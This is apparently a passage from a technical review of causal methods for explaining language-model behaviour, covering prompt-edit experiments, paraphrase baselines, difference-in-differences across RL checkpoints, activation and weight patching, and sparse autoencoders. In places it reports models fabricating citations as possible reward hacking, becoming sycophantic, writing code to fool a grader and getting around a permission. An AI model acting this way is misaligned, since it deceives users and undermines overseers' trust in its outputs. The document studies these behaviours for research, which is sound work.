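The test for whether a cue caused the answer is also imperfect. Two sampled answers can differ by chance, so a warning can appear even when the cue made no difference. If the model copies a solution that it could also have worked out, the answer is the same with and without the cue, and no warning appears. Developers also have to know in advance which cue to remove, which is much harder when the answer depends on something in the prompt that nobody thought to forbid.

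## Explaining a trained model's behaviour by editing its prompts

Ferreira and colleagues could correct their reward model only because they knew in advance which cue to remove. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such cues. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds surprising behaviour in a model's responses and edits the prompts to find out what triggers it.

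The researchers judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's response to a changed prompt. For example, if a model makes a mistake because of a misleading variable name, renaming the variable should prevent the mistake. Anyone who can use the model can test an explanation this way by changing the prompt and sampling again, whereas nobody has a list of the true causes of the model's behaviour to check it against.

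### Four steps from a conversation to an explanation

CHIVE first samples 30 responses from the target model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behaviour.

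In the third step, an agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and uses a yes-or-no question to measure how often the behaviour occurs. The question stays the same throughout, because an agent that could redefine the behaviour after seeing the results could make almost any edit look successful. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard explanations with low scores. An investigation typically costs one or two dollars.

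Selecting frequent behaviours introduces a small bias. Some behaviours pass the 30% threshold by luck, and these will tend to be rarer in the next batch regardless of the edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as effective only if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 30 responses.

### A function with misleading names

In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The agent tried these edits, among others:

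| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error (%) |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87 |
| "a" and "b" | 3 |
| "max" and "offset" | 7 |
| "a" and "min" | 17 |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57 |
| Original names, without the surrounding code | 93 |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what they do | 73 |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43 |

The first four rows come close to a factorial design. Keeping only "max" raises the error rate by 4 points over neutral names, and keeping only "min" raises it by 14, but keeping both raises it by 84. The interaction is therefore about 66 points, so neither name alone explains the increase.

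The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma notices the problem but avoids mentioning a bug to be helpful, because the error still occurred when the user asked it to point out bugs. The agent was too confident in rejecting this, since the request halved the error rate. The request also changed the task, so it is hard to say why the rate fell. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, since the written explanations may be partly wrong or leave out important causes.

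Editing the prompt can reveal a cause that the model's written reasoning omits. When asked to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Whether reading activations helps

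The researchers used CHIVE's results to test interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a model computes internally. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The false claims described edits that changed the behaviour's rate by at most 15 points. These claims were not obviously false, because the investigating agent had thought the edits worth trying.

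Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. The tool was either an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into features with short labels. All three had helped in earlier tests of discovering a quirk that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

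The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
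| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools also did not help when the target was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Allowing more calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 try overnight to find better prompts and settings.

The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only three. The predictor had to infer the link from hints, most of which were already visible in the conversation. In one case, Gemma filled in the Twitch channel "xqc" because it was the default value for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted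 that changing the default would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests were easier because a deliberately trained quirk shows up in the activations as something absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually already in the prompt. It isn't clear whether a habit learned in ordinary RL fine-tuning would be more like a trained quirk or a natural behaviour.

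The test also differs from how developers use these tools. Karvonen and colleagues note in a summary of the work that Anthropic mostly applies them where nobody can check the answer by editing a prompt, and to more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Anthropic's reports often describe what a model believed, such as that it viewed getting around a permission as legitimate. Such a statement is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently without that belief, which is again a causal claim. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They excluded activation patching from the test because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict.

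### Training a model to predict its own responses

A model might be better able than an outside observer to predict which prompt edits would change its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer yes or no to tens of thousands of CHIVE's claims about the models' own behaviour.

The training also helped on a different kind of test, in which a user adds an opinion to a question about who is to blame in a dispute. The researchers asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered. On new CHIVE claims, both models did about as well as Opus 4.8 did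 by reading the conversation.

When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and Qwen likewise predicted Llama's behaviour as well as Llama did. The models' accurate predictions therefore don't show that they learned to introspect. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong models, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong.

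### Comparing an edit with a harmless rewording

Any edit that changes a prompt's meaning also changes its wording, and language models are sensitive to wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that every such edit is therefore a compound treatment. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions where it should not matter, an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

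They propose to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the prompt's tokens. The size has to match because larger paraphrases have larger effects. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase went from 5% to 60% of the tokens. If p is the original prompt, p′ the edited one and p″ the paraphrase, the quantity to estimate is

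E[d(p, p′) − d(p, p″)]

where d measures how far apart the model's answers to two prompts are, for example by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities.

Several earlier findings looked weaker by this standard. A study of medical advice had reported that models were sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. When Yang and colleagues repeated it with two Llama models, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. On a benchmark of discrimination in decisions about people, none of 14 demographic effects exceeded the baseline, although some were large before the comparison. The benchmark's original study tested a different model, Claude 2.0, so this result doesn't show that its conclusion was wrong.

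Repeatedly sampling the original prompt isn't an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. In the medical study, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

One bias did survive. Qwen3-32B was asked whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, and changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of professor by about 0.5. This rarely changed the final answer, so the share of changed answers was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline.

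The direction of a change also matters. Suppose that swapping a patient's gender changes 14% of answers, always towards less treatment, while paraphrasing also changes 14%, half in each direction. The two rates are equal, but only the gender swap reduces treatment overall. An edit that changes answers no more often than a paraphrase does may therefore still bias them. The medical study also had only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make real effects harder to detect.

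CHIVE doesn't routinely compare its edits with paraphrases of the same size, but it has some protection against mistaking the effect of rewording for the effect of the intended change. Its threshold of 50 points is far above the rewording effects that Yang and colleagues measured. An agent also redid each edit from a description of its purpose, and about 90% of the claims still held. In the randomNum case, "upper" and "lower" replace the same two names as "a" and "b" but still suggest a range, so they can serve as a rough baseline. They lowered the error rate by 30 points, compared with 83 for "a" and "b", which leaves about 53 points after allowing for the change of wording.

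When researchers have a collection of existing texts and can't edit them, they face a related problem. Polite prompts, for example, may also be longer and clearer than rude ones. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish the natural effect of a feature, which includes whatever usually comes with it, from its isolated effect:

E[Y(1, C) − Y(0, C)]

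Here 1 means that the feature is present, 0 means that it is absent, and C is the rest of the text, which must have the same distribution in both cases. Their work is about human readers, but Y could also be a model's response.

Estimating a feature's isolated effect requires a numerical summary of the rest of the text. If the summary leaves out something that affects the response and tends to accompany the feature, the estimate is biased. A more detailed summary reduces that risk, but it may nearly reveal whether the feature is present, leaving few comparable texts with and without it. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate how much the omitted information would have to matter before the estimated effect could have the wrong sign.

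### The same edits before and after RL

Even a perfectly isolated edit shows only what triggers a behaviour in the finished model. Gemma may have learned in pretraining that functions with "min" and "max" in their names return values between the two, or a later reward may have favoured quick summaries over careful ones. The edits would give the same results in either case, so a researcher has to repeat them on an earlier checkpoint to learn which stage of training produced the behaviour.

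Let R(edit) be how often a behaviour occurs with the edit under study, and R(rewording) how often it occurs with a harmless rewording of similar size. The difference-in-differences is

[R_after(edit) − R_after(rewording)] − [R_before(edit) − R_before(rewording)]

In this invented example, users ask for an opinion on a poem, and the edit adds that they wrote it. The figures are the percentages of responses that praise the poem.

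| Prompt | Before RL | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Harmless rewording | 32 | 50 | +18 |
| User says they wrote it | 36 | 71 | +35 |

The difference-in-differences is (71 − 50) − (36 − 32) = 17 points. RL made the model more generous in general and more responsive to the claim of authorship. Using the original prompt for comparison would have given 20 points, 3 of which would have come from the model's greater sensitivity to wording.

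*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses difference-in-differences to measure how much a model memorises. Nobody can observe how the model would have done on its training examples if it hadn't trained on them, so the method has to assume that its performance on them would have changed by the same amount as its performance on other examples. In the poem example, the researcher can run every prompt on both checkpoints, so measuring the 17-point difference between these two models doesn't require that assumption.

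The result depends, however, on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose an edit raises praise from 10% to 20% before RL and from 40% to 60% after it. The effect has doubled in percentage points, but in both cases the edit multiplies the odds of praise by 2.25. In the ideal KL-anchored model, a reward that favoured praise equally under both prompts could produce this pattern, because it would multiply the odds by six for each prompt. A researcher who wants to show that RL made a model more sensitive to a cue should therefore check the odds as well.

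Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared responses with and without a request for citations in 12 open checkpoints, three base and nine post-trained. The request raised the share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. The difference-in-differences is 47.8 percentage points, or 33.5 under the scoring procedure Naboulsi preregistered. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised the rate much less, so length explains only part of the increase.

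The base models had low rates partly because they often failed to follow the instruction and gave no citations. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, which responded much like the post-trained models. The number of citations is also a mediator, because a response with more citations has more chances to include a fake one.

Naboulsi concludes that the experiment can't show whether a reward encouraged fabrication or whether post-trained models follow instructions more readily, including ones they can't carry out honestly. The comparison also covers all of post-training. Most of the rise in fabrication had happened by the end of SFT, and the rate was nearly the same after DPO as after the final stage.

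*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of RL by comparing checkpoints from just before and after the final training stage. It uses questions that both checkpoints answered correctly when the prompt contained no biasing cue. Susceptibility to the cues rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests.

The training stage that appears responsible for sycophancy can depend on how sycophancy is measured. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that RLVR added 11.7 points on one measure of sycophancy in Olmo 3, more than SFT or DPO did. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled during DPO, then stayed stable through RLVR. Both can be right, because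 a model may learn to share a user's opinions at one stage and to give in to pressure at another.

The RL stage is still a compound treatment, so in the poem example any of its rewards or the prompts used in training could have caused the 17 points. RL may also have made the model more responsive to personal details in general. To check this, the researcher could add an irrelevant detail, such as the user having found the poem on a train.

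Isolating the effect of one reward again requires repeating RL without it, with several seeds for each version. If the claim of authorship then raises praise by an average of 14 points compared with the rewording, instead of 21, that reward accounts for 7 of the 17 points.

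## Finding where in the network RL fine-tuning made a difference

Researchers can run the same prompts before and after RL to find out whether training made a model more responsive to a cue, such as a user's claim to have written a poem. To find which parts of the network produce the new response, they have to intervene inside it. They can plan these interventions using causal mediation analysis, in which fine-tuning is the treatment, the model's behaviour is the outcome, and each internal component is a possible mediator.

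Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an MLP block processes the information at each token. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Fine-tuning can therefore alter a component's output by changing that component's weights or those of earlier components.

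### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let a = 0 stand for the base model's weights and a = 1 for the tuned model's. For a given input, M(a) is one component's activation in the model with weights a. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome when the network has weights a but this component's activation comes from the model with weights a′. Then

total effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

indirect effect = E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

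direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

The total effect is the difference between the two models. The indirect effect is the change when only the component's activation switches to its tuned value, and the direct effect is the change when everything except that activation switches.

Researchers can change a neural network while holding an internal activation at the value it would have had without the change, which lets them measure direct and indirect effects by experiment. In medicine, estimates of these effects rest on strong assumptions, because nobody can observe a patient who takes a drug but whose blood pressure stays where it would have been without the drug.

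### Copying an activation from one model to the other

To estimate the indirect effect, the researcher runs the tuned model on some text and records one component's output at every token. They then run the base model on the same text, overwrite that component's output with the recorded values, and let the base model's own weights compute everything that follows. The share of the behavioural gap that this closes is

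(patched base − base) / (tuned − base)

Both models have to process the same text, because activations from two different answers would not line up. In 2024, Prakash and co-workers used this kind of patching to study entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where. They traced an improvement in this ability to one step of a mechanism the base model already had.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, putting the base model's activation into the tuned model. In this invented example, the outcome is the average probability that a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim.

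| Network | Component's activation | Probability of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.30 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.50 |
| Tuned | Base | 0.60 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 0.70 |

The total effect is 0.40. Adding the tuned activation to the base model produces 0.20 of this effect, or 50%, while removing it from the tuned model loses only 0.10, or 25%. The two estimates differ because the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. Perhaps another part that fine-tuning changed partly serves the same function and makes up for half of the loss. Measuring the outcome in log-odds gives nearly the same percentages, 50% and 26%.

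The direct effect is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, or 75% of the total, so the direct and indirect effects add up to 125%. The extra 25% comes from an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. To split the total exactly, the researcher has to change the component and the rest of the network one at a time. Changing the component first attributes 0.20 to it and 0.20 to the rest, while changing it last attributes 0.10 to it and 0.30 to the rest. Both splits are correct, so a component's percentage share of an effect is incomplete without the direction of the swap.

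The shares for different components also need not sum to 100%. If either of two components can produce the whole effect alone, adding either one to the base model closes the whole gap, while removing only one from the tuned model changes nothing. If both are necessary, adding only one closes none of the gap, and removing either one eliminates the effect. Double counting also occurs when one component feeds into another, since patching the first changes the second.

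### Two related methods

Researchers also use patching between two prompts in a single model, and some copy a component's weights instead of its activation.

| Method | Difference between the runs | What the researcher copies | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching between models | Weights | An activation | Which components transmit the effect of fine-tuning? |
| Patching between prompts | Input | An activation | Which components transmit the effect of the changed input? |
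| Weight patching | Weights | A component's weights | Which changed weights can produce the effect in the base model? |

Patching activations between a prompt where the user says they wrote a poem and one where they don't could show which attention heads make the fine-tuned model respond to the claim. Those heads may have done the same before RL, so this experiment alone doesn't show where training changed the network.

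Copying an activation also carries over the effects of every change earlier in the network. If fine-tuning changed a head's inputs but not its weights, patching its activation could close much of the gap, while copying its weights would do nothing. But copying weights can miss a component whose new weights matter only when it receives the tuned model's inputs.

### A small set of components in three fine-tuned models

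The most detailed test of patching between models concerns SFT. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open model, separately on mathematical word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA). Asiaee measured the average log-probability per token of the reference answer, including the token that ends it. Asiaee patched each of the model's 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks, ranked them by effect, and then patched the highest-ranked ones together. The table gives the percentage of the improvement that each patch recovered.

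| Patched components | GSM8K | MMLU | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 34 | 93 | 103 |
| Top 16 | 69 | 98 | 102 |
| All attention heads | 74 | 94 | 103 |
| All MLP blocks | −161 | 75 | 104 |
| All 408 components | 100 | 100 | 101 |

On GSM8K, inserting the tuned attention heads' outputs into the base model recovered 74% of the improvement. Inserting only the tuned MLP blocks' outputs made the model worse than before (−161%), presumably because those blocks rely on inputs that the base model's heads don't supply. Inserting both recovered all of the improvement. On PubMedQA, either group alone was enough. Shares above 100% mean that the hybrid model scored slightly better than the tuned model.

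The effect was concentrated in only five of 408 components, and they transmitted something fairly simple. The token that ends the answer accounted for 89% of the improvement on MMLU and about 62% on PubMedQA. Accuracy on MMLU stayed near chance, and the PubMedQA model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. On these two tasks, then, the top components mostly carried the habit of giving a short answer and stopping. On GSM8K, the end token accounted for only 6% of the improvement, and the effect was spread over many more components.

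### Whether patching predicts where to train

If a few components carry most of an improvement, a developer might hope to get the same improvement by training only those components. Asiaee proves a bound that shows when this should be possible:

loss of the local update ≤ loss of the tuned model + L(δ + ε)

Here δ is the average distance between the patched model's outputs and the tuned model's, ε is the distance between the patched model's outputs and those of a model with a local update, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. Choosing the right components can make δ small. But a patch supplies the correct activation for every input, whereas a local update has to compute it from the inputs the base model provides. If the update is too limited to do this, ε stays large even if the patch works well.

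Even when both distances are small, the bound guarantees only that a good update exists, not that training will find it. Asiaee did not measure δ or ε, but tested the question in practice by training adapters (small add-on modules) in selected layers of Pythia-410M. All the adapters compared had the same number of trainable parameters.

On GSM8K, adapters did worse in the layers that patching ranked highest (average loss 1.310) than in randomly chosen layers (1.278), and did best when the parameters were spread over every layer (1.227). On MMLU and PubMedQA, adapters placed by patching beat randomly placed ones in all three seeds, but by less than the variation between seeds. A few components recovered nearly all of the improvement on those two tasks, but three tasks are too few to establish that patching helps with placement in such cases.

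The test may also have underestimated patching. Asiaee chose the layers using only the attention heads' scores, even though MLP blocks often ranked among the top components and the adapters changed whole layers. Choosing layers from the full ranking might work better.

### Where changed weights produce a signal

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of copying directly. It used pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, mainly Llama-3.2-3B, so its results cover all of post-training, not RL alone. The task was to follow formatting instructions, such as writing only in capital letters.

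A long answer offers no single token by which to judge success, so the researchers used an internal measure. They averaged the difference between the tuned model's activations with and without the instruction, which gave a direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction to the base model made it follow the instruction more often. The outcome, F, was how closely a model's internal state matched that direction, and each component's share was

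[F(base with the component's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers. Weight patching picked out neurons (the individual units of MLP blocks) in earlier layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the tuned model's performance, but restoring those heads in the base model helped only a little. Restoring the early neurons helped much more.

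Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons generate a signal and the heads collect it and pass it on. To check this, they traced which neurons supplied the top 20 heads. On average, weight patching had also found about half of these neurons. For the other five instructions, the overlap averaged about 32%.

Single-neuron scores can miss part of this mechanism. Disabling a fairly small group of early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Testing every neuron in the 3-billion-parameter model was also slow, taking about 25 hours, so the researchers added an approximation that multiplies each weight's change by the sensitivity of F to that weight. The approximation took six seconds, and 80% of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the full test. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the agreement was only 49%.

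In a final comparison, the researchers copied the weights of each method's top 5% of components into the base model. The components chosen by weight patching restored more instruction-following than those chosen by activation patching. This is useful to someone who wants to transfer a skill, but a test that copies weights favours components selected by copying weights. The two methods also measure different things, so the result doesn't show that activation patching had found the wrong heads.

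### Features that RL strengthened in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied RL itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO and compared 13 checkpoints using a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features. Researchers label a feature by looking at the tokens on which it is most active. For an activation x, the calculation is

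z = TopK(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The first line scores every feature and keeps only the largest scores, and the second rebuilds the activation from them. In this study, each activation had 1,536 numbers and the dictionary had 12,288 features, of which 32 could be active at once.

Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints and then kept it fixed, so that feature 500, for example, is the same feature at every checkpoint. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features arbitrarily. A feature's drift is its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average in the base model.

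Only about ten features changed much. Those that grew stronger were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of new steps. Those that weakened were active on the names and units in a problem and on connecting phrases. Drift was also greater in later layers. However, the autoencoder captured just under half of the variation in the activations, so RL may have made other changes that this method could not detect.

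To test whether the strengthened features affected behaviour, the researchers added the features' directions to the base model's activations at layer 27 of 28, a technique called steering. They scored the answers with and without the format that the reward required.

| Model | Correct and in the required format (%) | Correct in any format (%) | Required format used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
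| Base with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After RL | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering reproduced RL's effect on answer format, but at this stage there was almost no gain in mathematical ability to reproduce. Accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose by only about 3 points after RL, well within the margin of error. As in Lyu's rescoring of other models, most of the apparent improvement came from how the model presented its answers. But after another 2,000 training steps, accuracy in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

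Du and colleagues write that steering recovers around 80% of RL's gain, but the figures in the table work out to 114% for correct answers in the required format. They tried four steering strengths and highlighted the best. At the highest strength, accuracy fell to zero.

The experiment shows that these features can produce the new format, but neither percentage is an indirect effect of RL. Steering adds the same directions at every token, with a strength the researcher chooses. To find out how much of RL's effect passes through the features, the researchers would have to patch them, setting each feature in the base model to the value it had in the RL-trained model at each token.

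A removal test gave a different result for another set of features, which the researchers had selected for their connection with arithmetic. Removing these from the RL-trained model lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point, and removing random sets had almost no effect. Yet setting the arithmetic features to a fixed level in the base model raised accuracy by at most 6 points, whereas RL raised it by about 34 in that evaluation.

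The arithmetic features may work only in combination with other changes. They stayed active while the RL-trained model wrote its answer, but faded in the base model. The asymmetry may also come from how the researchers removed the features. They took them out entirely, but measuring the direct effect requires setting them back to their base-model values. The base model also does arithmetic and may need the same features, so part of the 11.6-point loss could come from removing an ability the model had before RL.

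These tests all used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, RL strengthened similar formatting features, but the removal tests were inconclusive.

### A reshaped direction that did not control the move

A feature can change a lot during RL without controlling the behaviour that improved. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small models with GRPO to play noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 legal positions and a known best move in each. Their strongest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, chose the best move 8.0% of the time before training and 75.6% after.

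The researchers mapped the model's activations and measured how clearly different kinds of position separated along the map's main axis. They used the F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them. In layer 12, the F-statistic for whose turn it was fell from 5,285 to 316 during training, while the one for the stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. A simple classifier could read both facts almost perfectly from the activations before and after training, so RL had changed how prominent the information was without adding or removing it.

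A second measure, which did not depend on the map, confirmed only half of this. Along the largest direction, the share of variation that reflected whose turn it was fell from 15% to 6%, but the share that reflected the stage of the game stayed near 20%.

Nagar and Tan then patched activations between boards within the trained model. They built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece but had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and, at the last token before its answer, replaced its activations with those from the other board. Patching at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 cases, so the content of the inserted activations mattered. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

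In another test, pushing the activations along the direction that distinguishes X's turn from O's never made the model switch from one player's moves to the other's, although random pushes of the same size could disrupt its output when they were large enough. The direction that RL had reshaped in the middle layers was therefore not enough to determine the move.

The middle layers may still be important. The patch covered only the position where the model was about to answer. At layer 13, information about the board may still have been at the tokens that describe it, and attention heads could have moved it to the answer position in later layers. After the researchers changed the model's representation of whose turn it was, the model could also have recovered the turn from the prompt. The steering test used the turn direction, which had become less prominent, not the stage of the game, which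 the map suggested had become more prominent.

The patching experiment also compares two boards, not two models. It shows that the trained model's move depends on late-layer activations, but the untrained model's moves, which were mostly bad, may have depended on the same layers. To locate the improvement, the researchers could give both models the same board and copy the trained model's activations into the untrained one, layer by layer.

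### Stronger and more varied activity after RL

Other studies describe how a network differs after RL without testing whether the differences matter. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treated each model as a graph. The nodes were its attention and MLP blocks, and each edge carried one block's output to a later block. Removing an edge changes the model's loss by approximately

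−(gradient of the loss at the receiving block) · (signal along the edge)

This approximation lets a researcher score every edge at once instead of removing edges one by one. Zhang and colleagues compared four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. After online RL with PPO or GRPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers as it learns, the average size of the scores usually rose and the scores became more varied. On the MATH dataset, for example, the average size rose by about 7% in DeepSeekMath and 13% in a Mistral model when measured over the first half of a typical answer's length. The model trained with DPO showed no consistent pattern.

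Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL makes the flow of information more redundant and flexible, which might explain why RL-trained models generalise well. Their measurements are compatible with this, but the stronger activity could also be a side effect of training. Each edge score estimates the result of an intervention within one model. They never transferred a signal between models, so they can't tell whether the stronger edges contributed to the better answers.

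Differences in the text that the models processed could also explain the result. The researchers used only questions that both models had answered correctly and at similar length, but scored each model on its own answer, so a change in writing style could have changed the edge scores. Giving both models the same text would remove this difference. The contrast with DPO is also confounded, because the only DPO model came from a different family and was trained on different data.

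Large activation changes can be misleading about where an effect comes from. Asiaee fine-tuned three of the 16 attention heads in a small network, and ranking the heads by how much their activations had changed identified all three. Asiaee then altered three other heads so that their activations changed strongly but had little influence on the output. The overlap between the selected heads and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.48 for this ranking, compared with 0.80 for patching.

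The same thing happened in a larger Pythia model fine-tuned on PubMedQA, without any planted decoys. Patching the five components whose activations had changed most into the base model moved it further from the tuned model, recovering −71% of the improvement. Patching in the five components ranked highest by patching recovered 94%.

### Locating the effect of one reward

Patching between an RL-trained model and its predecessor can at best locate the effect of the whole RL stage. To locate the effect of one reward signal, a developer would have to patch between a model trained with that signal and one trained without it. If the model trained with the signal flatters users more often, patching would show which components could account for the difference.

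This comparison also needs several seeds, because training may put the same behaviour in different parts of the network each time. When Asiaee repeated fine-tuning with three seeds, the rankings of components had an average correlation of 0.96 between seeds on GSM8K, but only 0.44 on MMLU. The eight highest-ranked components for MMLU had an average overlap of 0.21. Some of this variation may come from the examples used for ranking, which also differed between seeds. If the location does vary, averaging each component's share of the effect across runs would make the effect look widely spread, even if every model concentrated it in a few components.

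## What happens to knowledge that the reward ignores

A model learns far more in pretraining than any one reward tests. After RL, it may have lost the untested knowledge, kept it without using it, or kept using it in a less prominent form. These outcomes are hard to tell apart in an ordinary language model, because nobody knows exactly what the model knew beforehand or which parts of that knowledge the reward made irrelevant. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built small artificial worlds in which both are known. They trained models in these worlds to predict tokens, then trained them further to earn a reward.

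### Belief states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of such a world, a stream of digits that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Someone who starts reading partway through has to work out where they are in the pattern. After "01" they know that the random digit comes next, since a 1 follows a 0 nowhere else. After "10" they can't tell, because either digit could be the random one. The next digit is 0 if the 0 was random and 1 if the 1 was random.

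A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal reader would give to the possible hidden states, which here are the three positions in the pattern. In the order fixed 0, fixed 1, random digit, the belief state is (0, 0, 1) after "01" and (½, ½, 0) after "10". Each new token x updates it by Bayes' rule:

b_new(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(x, s′ | s) / P(x)

The sum runs over the old hidden states s, and P(x, s′ | s) is the probability that state s produces x and leads to state s′.

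Both belief states in the example give 0 and 1 equal probability as the next digit. They differ about the digit after that, which is certain to be 0 after "01" but is 0 only a quarter of the time after "10". A good predictor therefore has to track a difference that doesn't yet affect its output. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on streams of this kind and found that a linear formula could recover the belief states from the activations, including differences with no effect on the next token.

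### A reward for half of the hidden state

In Li and colleagues' main world, the hidden state has a task part and a nuisance part, which change independently and can each take three values. The six possible tokens can be thought of as A, a, B, b, C and c. The letter matches the task part 85% of the time. The case depends on the nuisance part, with one value producing 95% capitals, another 95% small letters, and the third an even mix.

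The researchers trained four-layer transformers on this world until the models predicted almost as well as is mathematically possible. They then trained the models to respond to a query marker with a token. A response earned a reward of 1 if its letter matched the current task value, regardless of case, so "B" and "b" were equally good answers when the task value was B.

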